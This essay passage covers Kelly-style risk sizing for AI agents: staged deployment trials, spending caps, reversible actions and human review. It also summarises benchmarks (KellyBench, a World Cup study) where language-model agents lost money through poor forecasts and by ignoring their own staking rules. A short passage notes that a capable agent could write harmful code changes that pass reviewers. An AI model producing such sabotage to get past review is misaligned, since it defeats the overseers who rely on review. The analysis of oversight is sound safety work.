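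The developer could instead start with 100 copies and withdraw the model if any of them fails. If the flaw exists, the trial has a 63% chance of revealing it. A trial without failures lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 3.9%, and the developer can then release the other 900 copies. This plan lowers the expected number of failures from one to 0.43. The trial helps because all the copies would share the flaw, so failures in the first 100 are evidence about the rest. If every copy had a known, independent risk, the developer would learn nothing from the trial.

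But if a single failure would be ruinous, this plan hardly helps. If there is a flaw, at least one failure is almost certain by the time the developer has released all 1,000 copies. The chance of ruin stays close to 10% because a failure during the trial would be as ruinous as one afterwards. A trial can prevent ruin only if the flaw causes a less serious problem first.

Limited permissions can make that more likely. An agent that can spend at most 100 dollars without approval might reveal a flaw by making a small bad payment before anyone trusts it with a large one. The spending limit works like a bettor's stake because it caps each loss. Thousands of copies could each spend 100 dollars, so the developer would also need to cap their combined spending to limit the total loss.

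Developers can also require agents to prefer reversible actions, such as moving files to an archive instead of deleting them. This turns some permanent losses into temporary ones. The requirement has little downside when a reversible alternative exists, but some useful actions, such as sending an urgent message, have no such alternative.

A person could review each of these actions before the agent carries it out. If reviewers independently stopped 90% of catastrophic actions, the risk before review could be about ten times as high, or about 1 in 950 per deployment, and the system would still have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 deployments without a catastrophe.

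Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of harmful code changes from a capable agent than from a clumsy one. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted. A more capable agent could produce harmful changes that look reasonable. If reviewers stopped only half of those, the acceptable risk before review would fall to about 1 in 4,700. Developers who measured reviewers' success on a weaker system's mistakes would therefore overestimate how much risk they could accept before review, much as a bettor who overestimates the edge stakes too much.

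## How AI agents size their own bets

AI agents can now place bets, so researchers can directly observe whether the agents stake sensible amounts when their estimates are noisy. In April 2026, Grady and colleagues tested this with KellyBench, a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. An agent starts with a bankroll and bets through about 120 matchdays at a bookmaker's real odds. It can bet on a win for either team, on a draw, or on whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals.

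The agent has historical results and player statistics, and can write code to build forecasting models. After each matchday it receives the latest results. The reward is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so full Kelly on the posterior mean has the highest expected reward. Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that ended with nothing |
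|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Betting almost nothing would have worked better. The rules require at least one bet per matchday but allow penny stakes, so an agent that always bet a penny could have lost at most about £1.20 of its £220 bankroll, or 0.5%.

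### Why the agents lost money

Grady and colleagues identify poor forecasts as the main cause. They measure forecasts by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. On the bets the agents placed, every model's log loss was higher than the market's, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.054 to 0.080 for the others.

At fair odds, this gap is the growth that a full Kelly bettor with the same forecasts would lose on each bet. With a gap of 0.016 nats, that bettor would lose about 84% of their money over 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average. GPT-5.4 lost only 8%, probably because its stakes were much smaller. The gap also implies that the best fraction of Kelly was below one half, since growth at full Kelly would be negative. After the bookmaker's margin of about 5%, the best fraction may well have been zero.

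Even a small fraction of Kelly can be too much if the estimate is bad enough. On the first matchday of one run, Claude Opus 4.6 bet on Burnley, a newly promoted team, to beat the champions, Manchester City. Its forecasting model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on that estimate is 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent used quarter Kelly and staked £17 of its £220, which equals the full Kelly stake for a 19.4% chance. Manchester City won 3–0, and the agent also lost £11 on two other bets on the match.

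Many agents didn't follow the staking rules they had described. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it to place bets. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter Kelly function, but repeated errors in its commands kept it from using the function, and it eventually accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length and then mostly staked fixed percentages of its bankroll, between 4% and 8%.

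Fractional Kelly stakes can't reduce a bankroll to zero, so the agents in the six runs that ended with nothing must also have sized their bets wrongly. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro staked a flat £10 per bet, regardless of how much was left in its bankroll. In another, Kimi K2.5 overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet. Grady and colleagues describe GLM-5's bankrupt run as using quarter Kelly, but GLM-5 must have departed from that rule at some point.

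Clearer instructions may help with some of these failures. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the criteria that betting experts wrote for scoring strategies, which include points for fractional Kelly and for special treatment of promoted teams. The model then lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs, although it still didn't follow all of the criteria.

Some agents also failed to update their forecasts. Grady and colleagues count 7 runs in their table of failures in which the agent never retrained its forecasting model, although they describe this as a majority in the text. Runs that adapted fully during the season lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for those that didn't adapt at all. Part of that difference is probably due to the models themselves, since the strongest ones adapted most. But among Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the one that retrained daily gained 34%, while the other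 four lost 91% on average. Betting a smaller fraction of Kelly would have slowed these losses, but the forecasts would still have been out of date.

### Agents that cut their stakes

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its fraction of Kelly from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of drawdowns. In effect, it cut the weight on its own forecasts from 25% to 15% and put the rest on the market's. This made sense if its edges were real but smaller than it had estimated. If its bets had no edge after the bookmaker's margin, betting less would only slow its losses.

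GPT-5.4 went further in one run. Its forecasting model had a log loss of 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the market, and the agent concluded that it couldn't beat the odds. It then placed penny bets on about 60% of matchdays. The rules required it to keep betting, so this was as close as it could get to a Kelly fraction of zero.

After losing £28 on the Burnley match, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected its forecasts instead. It found that its model relied too much on how often home teams win, so it built a new one that moved its estimates closer to the bookmaker's odds. The bankroll had fallen to £135 but recovered to £219. Shrinking estimates towards the market's probabilities, after removing the bookmaker's margin, also eliminates bets with a small apparent edge, which lowering the Kelly fraction does not do.

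These are single runs in a single season, so luck may explain their results. Grady and colleagues also asked a person with two years' experience of football models to try the task. This bettor earned 5.1% on 39 bets, but would have had a 38% chance of losing money even if all their probabilities were right. The 25 AI runs covered the same matches, so an unusual season would affect them all.

The bookmaker's margin also made the test hard. An agent with no skill that staked 5% of its bankroll on every matchday would lose about a quarter of its money on average. The season finished before the models' training data ended, so the models may have remembered some results. However, Grady and colleagues told them to bet by fixed rules and found no sign of cheating. Newer models have replaced all five, so these losses are weak evidence about what current agents would do.

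### Betting on the World Cup

A later study avoided the memory problem by using matches that hadn't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) ran four AI agents on all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, the agents searched the web, estimated the probability of each result and decided whether to bet up to 100 imaginary dollars.

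| Agent | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Share of bets against the favourite | Correlation between stake and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | 58% | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 5% | 0.85 |

The agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. None of them beat the market on the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Claude narrowly had the best score of the four agents but the worst return. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, then often bet on draws and underdogs that it thought the market had underpriced, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Its bets against the favourite lost 24%. The optimizer's curse would lead us to expect this kind of disappointment.

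Grok's stakes rose with its confidence, so Ding and colleagues call its staking "Kelly-like." Kelly stakes depend partly on confidence. A bettor whose probability is five percentage points above the market's should stake 17% of wealth if the market's probability is 70%, and 7% if it is 30%. But a Kelly bettor stakes nothing without an edge over the market, however likely the result. Grok bet on every match, and its stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the edge it claimed.

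Each match in this experiment came with a new limit of 100 dollars, so gains and losses added up instead of compounding. The Kelly rule is therefore not the right standard here, and Gemini's large stakes were not a mistake in themselves. The experiment is better evidence of how agents choose bets than of how they manage a bankroll.

Favourites also did unusually well in this tournament. Staking 100 dollars on the favourite in every match would have earned 1,041 dollars, a return of 10%. Grok backed the favourite 95% of the time and earned about the same return, so its profit is little evidence of skill. The standard error of the return on 104 such bets is about 7 percentage points. It is larger for Claude, which made fewer bets at longer odds.

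Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four agents, but their own figures show this for only three. Grok earned 33% on its five bets against the favourite, though five bets are too few to show much.

### Training on a generalized Kelly objective

Developers can also train agents to grow wealth. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company behind KellyBench trained a language model in 147 environments. It used a method called generalized Kelly policy optimization in the environments where the goal is to build up wealth over a long period.

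In this kind of training, the model attempts the same task 16 times. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes its actions more or less likely, and by how much. Under a pure Kelly objective, the advantage would be the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, minus the average of that logarithm over the 16 attempts.

This fails if any attempt ends in ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one ruined attempt makes the group average minus infinity and leaves the other attempts without usable advantages. A bettor with logarithmic utility can avoid every bet that might lose everything, but a model in training will sometimes go broke before it learns to avoid such bets.

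Zarov and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with a power of wealth. If X is an attempt's final wealth divided by its starting wealth, then

advantage = (1/β) × [X^β/(group average of X^β) − 1].

As β approaches zero, this advantage becomes the Kelly advantage. At β = 1 it is risk-neutral, because it depends only on how far final wealth is above or below the group's average. For any positive β, a ruined attempt gets a finite advantage of −1/β.

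This β is separate from the β that measures a tilt towards a proxy, though the two are mathematically related because Zarov and colleagues derive their formula by reweighting the attempts in proportion to exp(β × logarithm of X). But here the reweighting only determines how much credit each finished attempt gets, and a higher β means more tolerance for risk. How far training moves the model from its base policy also depends on other settings, such as the number and size of training steps.

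The table shows the advantages in a made-up group of four attempts.

| Final wealth as a share of starting wealth | Kelly (β close to 0) | β = 0.2582 | Risk-neutral (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 1.84 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.43 |
| 1% | −3.45 | −2.46 | −0.99 |

If the last attempt had lost everything, its advantage would be minus infinity under Kelly, −3.87 at β = 0.2582 and −1 under risk neutrality. A risk-neutral objective therefore penalizes losing everything barely more than losing 99%, even though a 99% loss still leaves some money to bet with.

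Zarov and colleagues chose β = 0.2582 to keep training stable, because it gives the same lowest possible advantage, −√15, as the standard training method with groups of 16. The choice also affects how much risk the objective encourages. With large groups, training favours the strategy with the highest average value of X^β. On the 60% coin, that means staking 26.7% of wealth, a third more than the Kelly stake, which gives 88% of the maximum growth rate. The objective therefore encourages more risk than full Kelly but less than risk neutrality. Fractional Kelly would need a negative β, such as −1, which gives about half Kelly on this coin.

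Training of this kind could in principle teach an agent to allow for its own estimation errors, without anyone having to calculate the right fraction. The advantage depends on the agent's actual final wealth, so an agent that stakes too much on raw estimates should do worse than one that shrinks them. But the agent could only learn this for the kinds of error that occur in its training environments.

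On KellyBench, the trained model lost 4.4% when it worked alone, less than the average loss of any of the five models in the original test. It did worse in a team of copies, losing 11.5% with up to two assistants, 13.6% with up to four and 22.8% with up to eight. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, lost 98.7% when it worked alone.

The comparison with Nemotron doesn't isolate the effect of the Kelly objective, because the two models also differed in the rest of their training and used different software to place their bets. Zarov and colleagues leave a full evaluation of the method to a separate report.
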